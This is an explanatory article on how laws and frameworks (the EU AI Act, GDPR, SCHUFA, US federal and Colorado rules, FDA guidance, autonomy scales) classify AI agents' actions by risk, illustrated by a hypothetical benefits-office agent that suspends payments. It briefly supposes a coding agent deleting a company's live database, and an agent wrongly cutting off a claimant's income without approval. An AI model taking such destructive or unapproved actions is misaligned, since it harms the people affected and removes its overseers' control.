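# Risk tiers for autonomous AI actions and prohibited classes of unsupervised action

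## What risk tiers are and what they classify

A risk tier is a group of AI uses or actions that carry the same duties because a regulator judges their expected harm to be similar. AI exam grading, for instance, is in a stricter tier than spam filtering. Governments first drew up tiers for uses like these. Some frameworks now also sort individual actions, because companies and public offices run AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Under these frameworks, an agent may look up a record freely but needs a person's approval before it makes a payment. In both cases, the tier determines how much human supervision is necessary. A few acts are above the strictest tier because a law or a government reserves them for people. The best-known example is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

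### Duties that rise with expected harm

Lawmakers call this method risk-based regulation. It places no duties on harmless uses, adds duties as the expected harm grows, and prohibits the most dangerous uses. The most developed scheme for AI is the European Union's 2024 AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The Act gives no formula for combining them. The obvious choice is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm, but this can give very different dangers the same score. A one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths both come to an expected 0.001 deaths. Many regulators would still be stricter about the thousand deaths, because a disaster on that scale leaves no room to correct the mistake.

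Two older principles of European law influence where the lines between tiers go. Proportionality rules out burdens heavier than the aim requires, which keeps most software free of duties. Precaution allows a ban without proof of harm if the harm could be grave. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, connects both to a safety regulation test called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". ALARP divides risks into three bands: those that are intolerable, those that are tolerable once the operator has reduced them until the burden of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and those small enough to leave alone. On Teichmann's reading, the AI Act's bans cover the intolerable band and its strictest requirements cover the middle one.

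ALARP fits the AI Act loosely. It suits a chemical plant, where an engineer can estimate injuries per year, but the Act also counts harm to fundamental rights as risk. Teichmann points out that the Act sets no numerical threshold for how much bias or loss of privacy is acceptable. A tier under the Act therefore reflects a political judgement more than a measurement, and better data alone will not settle every dispute about where a system belongs.

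The AI Act has four risk categories. The highest is prohibited practices, of which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. These practices are unlawful even under human supervision. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit, may go on the market but must meet strict requirements, including human oversight. Systems in the third category have only transparency duties. Users must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. All other systems are minimal risk and carry no duties under the Act. These are the vast majority of AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial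 intelligence system* (2025). After a 2026 amendment, the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### AI systems, AI agents and their supervisors

Under Article 3(1) of the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after its release, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Because the definition covers recommendations as well as decisions, a provider cannot avoid the Act merely by leaving the final decision to a person.

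Under the European Commission's guidelines, the AI Act does not cover programs that only execute rules that people wrote, such as a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month. A program that stops every welfare payment whose renewal form arrives late would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason, however much harm it did.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change things outside it. A tool is any software through which the agent acts, such as a database connection, an e-mail account or a payment interface. The AI Act does not define "AI agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls the omission deliberate, since the Act regulates systems whatever their architecture. There is no consensus on a definition elsewhere either, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for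 Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

Definitions of an AI agent differ mostly in breadth. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in *How to Count AIs* (2026), covers any automated entity that responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which arguably includes a thermostat. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) reserves the term for systems in which a language model decides during the task which actions to take, how many, and in what order. Actions can be as small as fetching information from a website or clicking a button on the user's behalf, two examples given in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Tools are the important element for risk. A language model that drafts a letter only produces text, but when an agent uses a tool to send the letter, someone else receives it and may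 act on it.

It was initially unclear whether the AI Act covered agents. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported a warning from Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the definition of an AI system might not capture what agents do autonomously. The Commission has since said that the Act fully covers agents, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). The Act's wording supports the Commission. The Commission's page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and executes actions that may affect that environment, which is very close to the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). An agent's payment order influences a virtual environment at least as clearly as a forecast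 does.

People can supervise an agent in two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Real deployments mix the two. IMDA describes four settings, in which a person approves every step, approves only significant steps such as writing to a database, approves only critical steps such as deleting it, or only observes. In the loosest setting, a person may only audit actions afterwards, which does not count as being on the loop because it is too late to stop them. IMDA acknowledges that continuous oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale, which gives organisations a reason to loosen supervision.

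### A benefits office and its agent

Suppose a city benefits office uses an AI agent on its housing support cases. The agent reads one claimant's file, including the income she declared and the payroll data the office receives from employers. It flags a mismatch because the payroll data show wages she did not declare. It recommends suspending her payment. It then suspends the payment, and she does not receive next month's money. The wages may be hers, or they may belong to somebody with a similar name.

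Although the case is imaginary, its steps are ordinary. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include systems that flag sickness-benefit applications for possible fraud, systems that recommend to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit, and systems that decide eligibility themselves.

### What a tier attaches to

This agent's tier depends on what the scheme classifies. The AI Act mostly classifies uses, based on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits is a high-risk purpose because, according to *Recital 58*, claimants typically depend on the money and are vulnerable in relation to the authority that pays it.

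The office's agent is therefore high-risk from the moment it opens the file, even if an official makes every final decision. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), as read by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, treat human involvement as a duty that follows from high-risk status and does not change it. Dividing the work into small steps does not avoid the classification either, because the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm. A separate tool that only summarised medical reports, for a case handler who still had to review them, could be exempt. That exemption does not apply to the benefits agent's reading step, because the step contributes to the suspension.

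The Act has another route to high-risk status, which classifies products. Under this route, AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The software in a surgical robot is a typical case. A benefits agent is not part of any such product, so this route gives it no tier, although the same language model could underlie both the agent and the robot's software.

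Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Reading the claimant's file is not such a decision, and flagging it usually isn't either. A recommendation generally falls outside the rule too, provided that an official really assesses it. If the agent suspends the payment on its own, Article 22 applies. Whether the rule covers the agent therefore depends on human involvement, which doesn't affect the agent's classification under the AI Act. The simple program that stops payments when a form is late probably falls outside the AI Act, but Article 22 can still apply to it because the rule covers automated processing of any kind.

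Singapore's framework can classify a single action. IMDA tells organisations to judge the risk of an agent's actions by factors including scope and reversibility, and to separate actions that only read data from those that write it. Reading the file is therefore low risk as long as the data stay inside the office. The flag adds a note to the record, which a clerk can delete. The suspension, in the same case, ranks near the top of the scale because it writes to the payment system and takes away somebody's income. For high-stakes or irreversible actions, IMDA recommends a checkpoint requiring human approval. These details come from the framework's first version, published in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA updated it that May with case studies and further practices for multi-agent systems.

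What a scheme classifies also determines which dangers it misses. For example, a coding agent might delete a company's live database. In the mapping by Nannini and colleagues, coding agents are subject to transparency duties under the AI Act, and to EU cybersecurity law if their code goes into digital products, but neither requires a person to approve the deletion. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply either, because the deletion is not a decision about a person. IMDA, however, lists deleting a database as an example of a critical step that needs human approval.

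Sorting by action also has a weakness. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that the implications of each step an agent takes depend on the steps before it. An otherwise harmless e-mail becomes risky if the agent has just read a confidential file. Classifying whole uses avoids that problem. It is also practical, because a provider knows the agent's intended purpose before the first sale, when nobody can yet list everything the agent will do. But these tiers are coarse, so the benefits agent has the same classification when it reads a date of birth as when it cuts off someone's rent money.

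An organisation can rarely choose just one scheme. In the mapping by Nannini and colleagues, a recruitment agent that ranks candidates and drafts rejection e-mails is high-risk under the AI Act and also raises issues under Article 22. They advise providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is sensible because the inventory is useful whatever a law classifies.

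For the benefits office, the inventory leads to three questions. The first is whether the system informed an official, steered her decision, or acted in her place. The second is who knew enough to stop it and could have done so before the payment was missed. The third is how badly an error would affect a claimant whose rent is due on the first of the month.

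## Where advice ends and action begins

The benefits agent reads a claimant's file, flags a mismatch, recommends a suspension and then suspends her payment. Only the suspension costs her money, so the earlier steps could all be called advice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such work more finely, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The model, intended to help engineers decide which functions to automate and to what extent, gives each stage its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic.

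In the benefits case, opening the file and fetching the payroll data are acquisition. Comparing the two incomes and flagging the mismatch are analysis. Recommending a suspension is selection, and suspending the benefits is the last stage, which carries out the recommendation. An advisory output can come from any stage before the last, since it has no effect until a person acts on it.

An action is autonomous only when the machine both selects it and carries it out. If an official decides to suspend a payment and clicks a button, the payment system carries out her decision automatically, but hardly anyone would call that an autonomous action. If an agent recommends the suspension and it takes effect after two days unless an official objects, the agent has in practice selected it, even if the office calls it a recommendation.

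A mistake at one stage can also cause mistakes at later stages. Suppose the agent fetches the payroll record of another woman with a similar name. An official who takes over at the selection stage sees undeclared wages in the file and reasonably suspends the payment. The error happened during acquisition, where automation looks most harmless. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it. An official who used to compare the records herself now checks the agent's comparison.

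### Why advice gets lighter treatment

The usual argument for putting advice in a lower tier is that the output has no effect until a person acts on it, and that person can depart from it and sometimes does. On this view, errors therefore come to light before they hurt anyone, and regulators can keep the strictest duties for systems that act by themselves.

An official who rejects a mistaken recommendation loses a few minutes, while a claimant can lose her home because of a mistaken suspension. Strict duties on advice can also delay useful tools. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes complaints about earlier US guidance on medical software. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that unnecessary conditions were inhibiting innovation.

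In some workflows, though, the output takes effect without anyone reviewing it first. A fraud flag may freeze a claimant's renewal until someone clears it, so she goes without money before any official has decided anything. An agent can also do harm by producing no output. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI in a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21. Its account of how risks arise includes an AI application that "silently declines to take an action". If an agent picks out hardship claims for urgent review, officials look at the claims it picked but not at the ones it passed over.

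Officials also need enough information and time to decide whether to disagree, in addition to formal permission to do so. An official who sees only the agent's two-line summary is allowed to refuse to sign but has no basis for refusing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user cannot adequately consider other information.

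A reviewer who often disagrees with the agent may still miss its errors. Suppose the agent recommends 1,000 suspensions, of which 50 are wrong, and officials reject 30. If they reject only wrong recommendations, 20 wrong suspensions still go through. If they reject files roughly at random, they catch one or two of the 50 and block 28 or 29 correct suspensions. The office records 30 rejections in either case.

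The argument for leniency therefore holds for some advice and fails for the rest. Lawmakers have tried several ways of telling the two apart.

### The AI Act's four exemptions

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a provider may exempt a system from the high-risk requirements even if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The exemption exists because some tasks are too minor to materially influence a decision. An output has material influence if it affects the substance of a decision, and so its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 describe four exempt tasks. A system needs to fit only one, but the Commission reads all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

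| Task | Can be exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Ranking the documents or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, for quality assurance | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
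| Preparing for an assessment | Listing the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the specific case |

Most of these distinctions depend on whether the system assesses the case. A tool that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can be exempt because it doesn't assess any applicant. It would lose the exemption if it ranked them, because an official with 300 applications will probably start at the top of the ranking and may never reach the bottom. The visa tool in the table would also lose its exemption if it hid documents or suggested next steps.

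The deciding factors for preparatory work are the task's role in the process and how close it comes to the final human decision. General information about the law is far enough from that decision, but a recommendation in a specific case is not, and the Commission regards it as playing "a decisive role" in the decision.

The exemption for detecting patterns is more permissive. A system may compare a teacher's grades with her earlier grading and flag an anomaly, and she or a colleague may then change a grade because of it. But the original assessment must already be complete, and the human review that follows must be meaningful and comprehensive. For the other exempt tasks, human involvement is at most evidence that the task is minor.

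On this reading, a separate tool that returned incomplete forms to claimants could be exempt. The benefits agent also marks a problem in a file, but it evaluates the claimant's case by comparing her statement with other data and implying that she concealed wages.

No exemption is available, also, to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling. Rating the risk that a shipment breaks customs rules is not profiling either, in the Commission's example, because the system evaluates goods. A tool that looks for anomalies in past hiring decisions does profile people if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The benefits agent evaluates a claimant's income and, by implication, her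 honesty, so it probably profiles people. That would make its flag high-risk even if the flag were only preparatory.

The exemptions are weakest in the early stages of the four-stage model. A tool that lists the relevant legal provisions can leave out the one that would have saved the claimant's payment, and the official may never notice. The draft fairly says that such a tool is not meant to analyse individual cases, but it is wrong to treat the tool as harmless for that reason.

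Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the requirements.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

The AI Act's exemptions depend on the task the provider intends a system to perform. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) looked instead at what people did with an output. The case, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on decisions based solely on automated processing.

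Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer whose credit application failed because of a SCHUFA score. He asked for information about the logic behind the score and for his data to be erased. The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden then asked the CJEU whether producing such a score is itself an automated decision.

SCHUFA made the argument for leniency, saying that it only calculated a probability and that any harm came from the independent decision of the company that used the score. The CJEU rejected this argument, according to the National Law Review. The Court based its reasoning on how lenders behaved. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The Court took this description from the Wiesbaden court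 rather than measuring it itself, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. It then returned the case to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption permitted the scoring anyway.

Of the four stages, a credit score belongs to analysis, but the CJEU treated it as a decision because so little happened between the score and the refusal. This makes practical sense for the applicant, because without the ruling the bank and the agency could each have sent him to the other. The bank may not know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency can say that it did not refuse him.

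The test is harder on SCHUFA, whose legal position now depends on how its customers use its scores, so the same score could count as a decision at one bank and as information at another. The test also sets no numerical threshold for "strongly". The ruling deals with a score that one organisation passes to another, so it applies only by analogy to the benefits office, where the agent and the official work for the same employer.

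### Tests of influence in the United States

Under M-25-21, an AI use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced used the same phrase, according to the Federation of American Scientists. High-impact uses require testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and suitable human oversight. The people affected must also have access to human review and appeal when appropriate.

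OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. It presumes that some uses are high-impact, including decisions on continued eligibility for benefits and detection of fraud against government services. If a federal agency ran the benefits agent, the presumption would cover both the flag and the recommendation. But the agency could rebut the presumption in writing by showing that the output was not a principal basis for what officials did.

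In August 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) explained how the Office of Personnel Management, which Kupor directs, interprets the test of whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision. An agency should identify "what in fact supplies the justification for the decision". If software summarises a job applicant's documents and an official then reads the documents and bases the decision on them, the summary is generally not a principal basis. If officials merely ratify the output, it is a principal basis, even if the process formally includes a review step. Kupor singles out rejections, where an official whose recorded reasons only restate the machine's has not supplied a justification of her own.

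Kupor extends this even to software that scores and ranks candidates, which can stay out of the high-impact tier if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and certifies the result on that basis. Under the EU draft, ranking is more than a narrow procedural task, and adding a reviewer does not restore the exemption. The same recruitment software could therefore fall in the strict tier in the EU but not in the US.

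The American approach is more accurate in principle because it follows what officials really do, but it is also easier to abuse. An agency that wants to avoid the extra duties decides for itself whether its officials review independently, and an official who has already seen the machine's answer can write up reasons that look like her own. An agency that declares its reviews independent also escapes the mandatory testing and monitoring that might have shown they were not. Kupor reduces the problem by asking agencies to check accuracy through sampling, and his model wording commits them to reconsider if audits show that the review is not working.

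Colorado has moved to a lower threshold with lighter duties. Its 2024 AI law applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions but never took effect, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026). The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

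The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when an output materially influences a decision in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance "by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Summarising or organising information for a human reviewer does not count if the system draws no inference that influences the outcome. Both the wording and the exclusions resemble the EU's "material influence" test.

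A recommendation that is one factor among five could meet Colorado's test without being a principal basis under M-25-21. Colorado's lower threshold is easier to justify because the requirements it triggers are lighter. Those covered must mainly notify people, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and offer correction of wrong data and a human review as far as is commercially reasonable. The EU has a similarly low threshold but much heavier requirements.

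Colorado's law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology. An operator could argue that the benefits agent's flag is fraud prevention and so outside the law, although the recommendation to suspend is hard to describe as anything but a decision about eligibility. If that argument succeeded, a claimant could lose her payment because of a flag the law did not cover.

### Medical advice that a doctor can check

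Medicine has a longer history of regulating advice from software. In the United States, software that supports diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device under FDA oversight unless it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional or give her recommendations. And it must let her independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

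This test differs from the others in its last criterion, which requires the developer to give the doctor the means to disagree. The FDA recommends providing a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, along with relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review this information. A tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking and test results can therefore be exempt from oversight, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Software that gives recommendations to patients is still a device, no matter how well the developer explains it.

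The FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the revision significant but "a bit confusing", because such software still counts as a device under the new guidance. However, the agency will not enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may now recommend one particular antibiotic based on symptoms and earlier treatment.

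The change is sensible, because a list with one good option and four bad ones gives a doctor no more real choice than a single answer does. But it relies more on her ability to check the answer. A benefits official is often less able to do that than a doctor, who can examine the patient, because the official may have only the file that the agent assembled.

### A recommendation that staff follow 99% of the time

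Suppose officials at the benefits office follow the agent's recommendations in 99% of cases. The office maintains that the agent only advises, but a claimant's lawyer argues that the agent makes the decisions and the officials just sign them.

The rate at which officials accept recommendations is irrelevant under the AI Act, because recommendations in specific cases fall outside the exemption for preparatory work even if officials reject half of them. Colorado's test would almost certainly cover them too, since it lists recommending as a form of influence. The rate matters most under the SCHUFA ruling, where 99% would easily fit "almost all cases". Under M-25-21, a rate that high would be grounds for suspicion, but an agency could still show that its officials had reached the same conclusions from the evidence. The FDA's criteria do not cover benefits, but if they were applied by analogy,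 the result would depend on whether officials had the time and information to check the recommendations.

The disagreement is understandable, because a 99% follow rate doesn't show how often officials reject suspensions. If the agent recommends continuing 9,800 payments and suspending 200, officials who reject 100 of the suspensions and accept everything else have followed 99% of its recommendations but stopped half of the suspensions. The lawyer should therefore ask how often officials follow recommendations to suspend. The SCHUFA ruling likewise rested on how often low scores led to refusals, not on how often banks agreed with the scores overall.

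Even if the 99% applies to suspensions alone, we can learn little from it until someone estimates how often the agent is wrong. If a share *e* of its recommendations is wrong and officials reject a share *r*, then at least *e* − *r* of all recommendations are wrong suspensions that officials approve. With 5% wrong and 1% rejected, that is at least 4%, so officials miss at least four of every five errors. With 1% wrong and 1% rejected, they might be catching every error or none. We would expect high agreement both from a careful office with an accurate agent and from an office where nobody reads the files.

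A legal limit on how often officials may follow recommendations would be a mistake, because they could meet it by rejecting a few sound ones each month. Those rejections would harm some claimants or waste public money without improving anyone's judgement.

A better check is to give officials a random sample of files without the agent's flag or recommendation and compare their decisions with the agent's. If they agree with the agent 99% of the time, the recommendation is changing few outcomes. If they agree only 90% of the time, showing them the recommendation appears to change about nine decisions in every hundred. Some of those changes may be improvements, since officials make mistakes too. To find out, a second reviewer would have to check the disputed files against the employers' original records, because a payroll entry for the wrong woman would mislead both the officials and the agent.

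Until an office has run such a check, it should supervise a recommendation to suspend payments as strictly as the suspension itself. The extra supervision may waste some staff time, but without it a mistaken suspension could go unnoticed until the claimant needs the money for rent.

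## Levels of autonomy and whether more autonomy means more risk

If the benefits office starts letting its agent suspend payments without waiting for an official, the agent becomes more autonomous, and many proposals would move it to a higher risk tier for that reason alone. Autonomy here means the extent to which designers let a system operate without human involvement, a definition adapted from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. Whether more autonomy means more risk depends on the system's capability, reach and permission, which people often confuse with autonomy.

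### Autonomy, capability, reach and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, uses separate scales to rate an agent's capability, which is what it is technically able to do, and its permission, which is what the organisation allows it to do. The framework compares agents with employees, who may be able to do a task and still need a manager's approval first. An agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. The organisation then chooses that level or a lower one, depending on the possible impact, how reversible the actions are and who is accountable for them.

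An organisation decides which actions an agent may take and how independently it may take them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats these as separate decisions. Under its scheme, the benefits office could allow its agent to suspend payments but still require an official to approve each suspension.

An agent's reach is what its tools let it change. Feng and his co-authors call this agency. In their example, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but very little reach. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy but wide reach.

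A better language model might make fewer mistakes about a claimant's wages, but it can stop her payments only if it has access to the payment system. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, make a similar point about laws that target the most advanced models. They argue that a small, old model that runs in a loop and can write to a database is highly agentic, while a huge model that only produces text has no agency. They want regulators to look at tool permissions and the barriers between an agent and other systems.

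Osmond and Jego also reject the idea of levels. They see autonomy as a structural change from producing one output to repeatedly reasoning, acting and observing the result. That change is important, but their objection goes too far, because two agents can run the same loop and still differ greatly if one needs approval for each suspension and the other never does.

### Who takes over when a car's system fails

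The best-known scale of automation is for cars. SAE International's standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels. Level 0 has no driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the system handles steering, speed or both while a human driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is switched on.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in their fallback, which is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was built for. At Level 3, a person must take over on request. The technically equivalent international version, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), describes the system as continuing to drive for at least several seconds after it asks. A Level 3 system for traffic jams might ask the person to steer around a crash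 scene. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. After a failure, a Level 4 car might turn on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help. A Level 5 car can do the same, and its designers have not limited it to particular roads or conditions.

A Level 3 car and a Level 4 car may drive identically until something goes wrong, but regulators have good reason to distinguish them because a Level 3 car needs somebody ready to drive. NHTSA (2024), the US road safety regulator, proposed a voluntary programme whose two steps depend on whether a vehicle's operations require fallback personnel.

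An SAE level describes the role a driving feature is designed to leave to a person, regardless of what that person actually does. Someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, not the whole car, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 while it parks itself.

### Five roles for an agent's user

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for AI agents by the user's role. They describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request, to show that autonomy is a design choice and does not simply follow from capability. The table applies their roles to the benefits office.

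| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | An official works through the file and asks the agent to compare two figures |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | An official checks the claimant's identity while the agent compares her incomes |
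| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent leads | The agent plans the review and asks which payroll records to trust |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves problems and approves consequential actions | The agent finishes the case and asks for approval to suspend the payment |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can switch the agent off | The agent suspends the payment, and an official sees it in the log |

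The top level of autonomy varies between schemes. Feng and his co-authors give the observer only an emergency off-switch, with no way to change what the agent is doing. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five roles for regulated work such as public administration, but lets the observer intervene. The difference matters to claimants because an official who can cancel one claimant's suspension will probably do so when she sees a mistake, but may hesitate to shut down the whole agent and delay everybody else's case.

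The difference in risk between Levels 4 and 5 can also be smaller than it appears. For example, Feng and his co-authors think an agent that can earn money after a simple approval from its user is about as risky as one that does so alone.

### Two agents at the same level

The benefits office could run two agents at the observer level, so that both have the same autonomy and neither waits for approval. One posts summaries of new housing legislation on an internal dashboard, and the other suspends payments. If the first misreads a law, an official may repeat the mistake, but she can check the summary against the law before she decides a case. If the second misreads a payroll record, a claimant may be unable to pay her rent.

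Safin and Balta capture this difference with a second five-level scale. At the first level, an agent only reasons about text it is given. The second level adds safe local tools, the third adds read-only access to outside sources, the fourth adds changes that are easy to reverse, and the fifth adds changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments. The legislation agent is at the third level and the suspension agent is at the fifth. Safin and Balta consider fully autonomous monitoring workable even under strict compliance rules, as long as the agent cannot alter any official record.

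They also treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. An official's approval may prevent a wrong suspension, but it does not make one easier to undo. An agent can therefore be dangerous at a low level of autonomy if a person uses it to carry out powerful actions one at a time.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) judge a fully autonomous agent that can only read data to be less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. This comparison considers only the actions, and they acknowledge that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier. It still rules out sorting agents by autonomy alone.

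### Why more autonomy could justify a higher tier

The usual argument for putting more autonomous systems in stricter tiers compares systems that are otherwise alike. Under *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), an agent that works for long periods with delegated authority over external actions moves towards the highest tier, even if its capabilities alone would put it one tier lower. The paper's reason is that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single malfunction or misuse. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and also calls for stricter controls at higher levels of autonomy.

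A simple model helps show when this argument holds. Let *e* be the share of an agent's actions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors caught before they take effect, and *s* the average harm from an error that gets through. Expected harm per action is *e*(1 − *c*)*s*. Capability mostly affects *e*, reach mostly affects *s*, and autonomy mostly affects *c*. If the office removes its approvers and changes nothing else, *c* falls and expected harm rises, provided the approvers were catching some errors.

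Autonomy also lets errors build up. If each step of a task has an independent 1% chance of going wrong and nobody corrects mistakes, a 20-step task has an 18% chance of at least one error, and a 100-step task has a 63% chance. These figures may be too high, because agents sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. But a wrong payroll record at step 2 can also cause errors at every later step. A person who checks the work halfway through might catch the mistake before it affects the remaining steps.

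Speed makes the problem worse. An official who decides 30 cases a day will probably hear the first complaints before a faulty payroll feed has affected many people. An agent could decide 10,000 cases overnight, before anyone is in the office to take a complaint.

These are good reasons to demand more of an agent when an office removes its human checks, but weaker reasons for ranking one agent above another, because *e* and *s* may differ too. Checks also don't have to come from a person.

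### When a safe stop is better than a human fallback

Hsu, a former acting head of the US national bank regulator, and colleagues challenge the idea that each step up in autonomy adds risk. Their working draft defines five tiers by what the agent does and by who or what provides the fallback. In T3, the second-highest tier, the agent handles a whole task and asks a person for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. In T4, the highest tier, the agent acts without real-time approval, software blocks anything outside its limits, and the system itself must move to a tested safe state if it cannot continue. Their example of T4 is software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds.

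They argue that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. According to the research they cite, people who monitor a competent machine tend to become slow and disengaged, and then have to take over at the most difficult moment. Similarly, the driving standard allows a Level 4 or 5 system to be designed to prevent a person from taking over during a failure, to reduce the risk of a crash.

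The same could happen at the benefits office. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposed suspensions are wrong, 30 of them because the agent confused two people with similar names. The tired officials who approve suspensions catch only 5 of the 50, so 45 wrong suspensions go through. A fully automated version has no approvers, but its software checks that the identity number on the payroll record matches the claimant's. If it doesn't, the software blocks the suspension, the payment continues and the case goes to an official. This version is more autonomous but does less than half the harm, because it stops all 30 mix-ups and lets only 20 wrong suspensions through.

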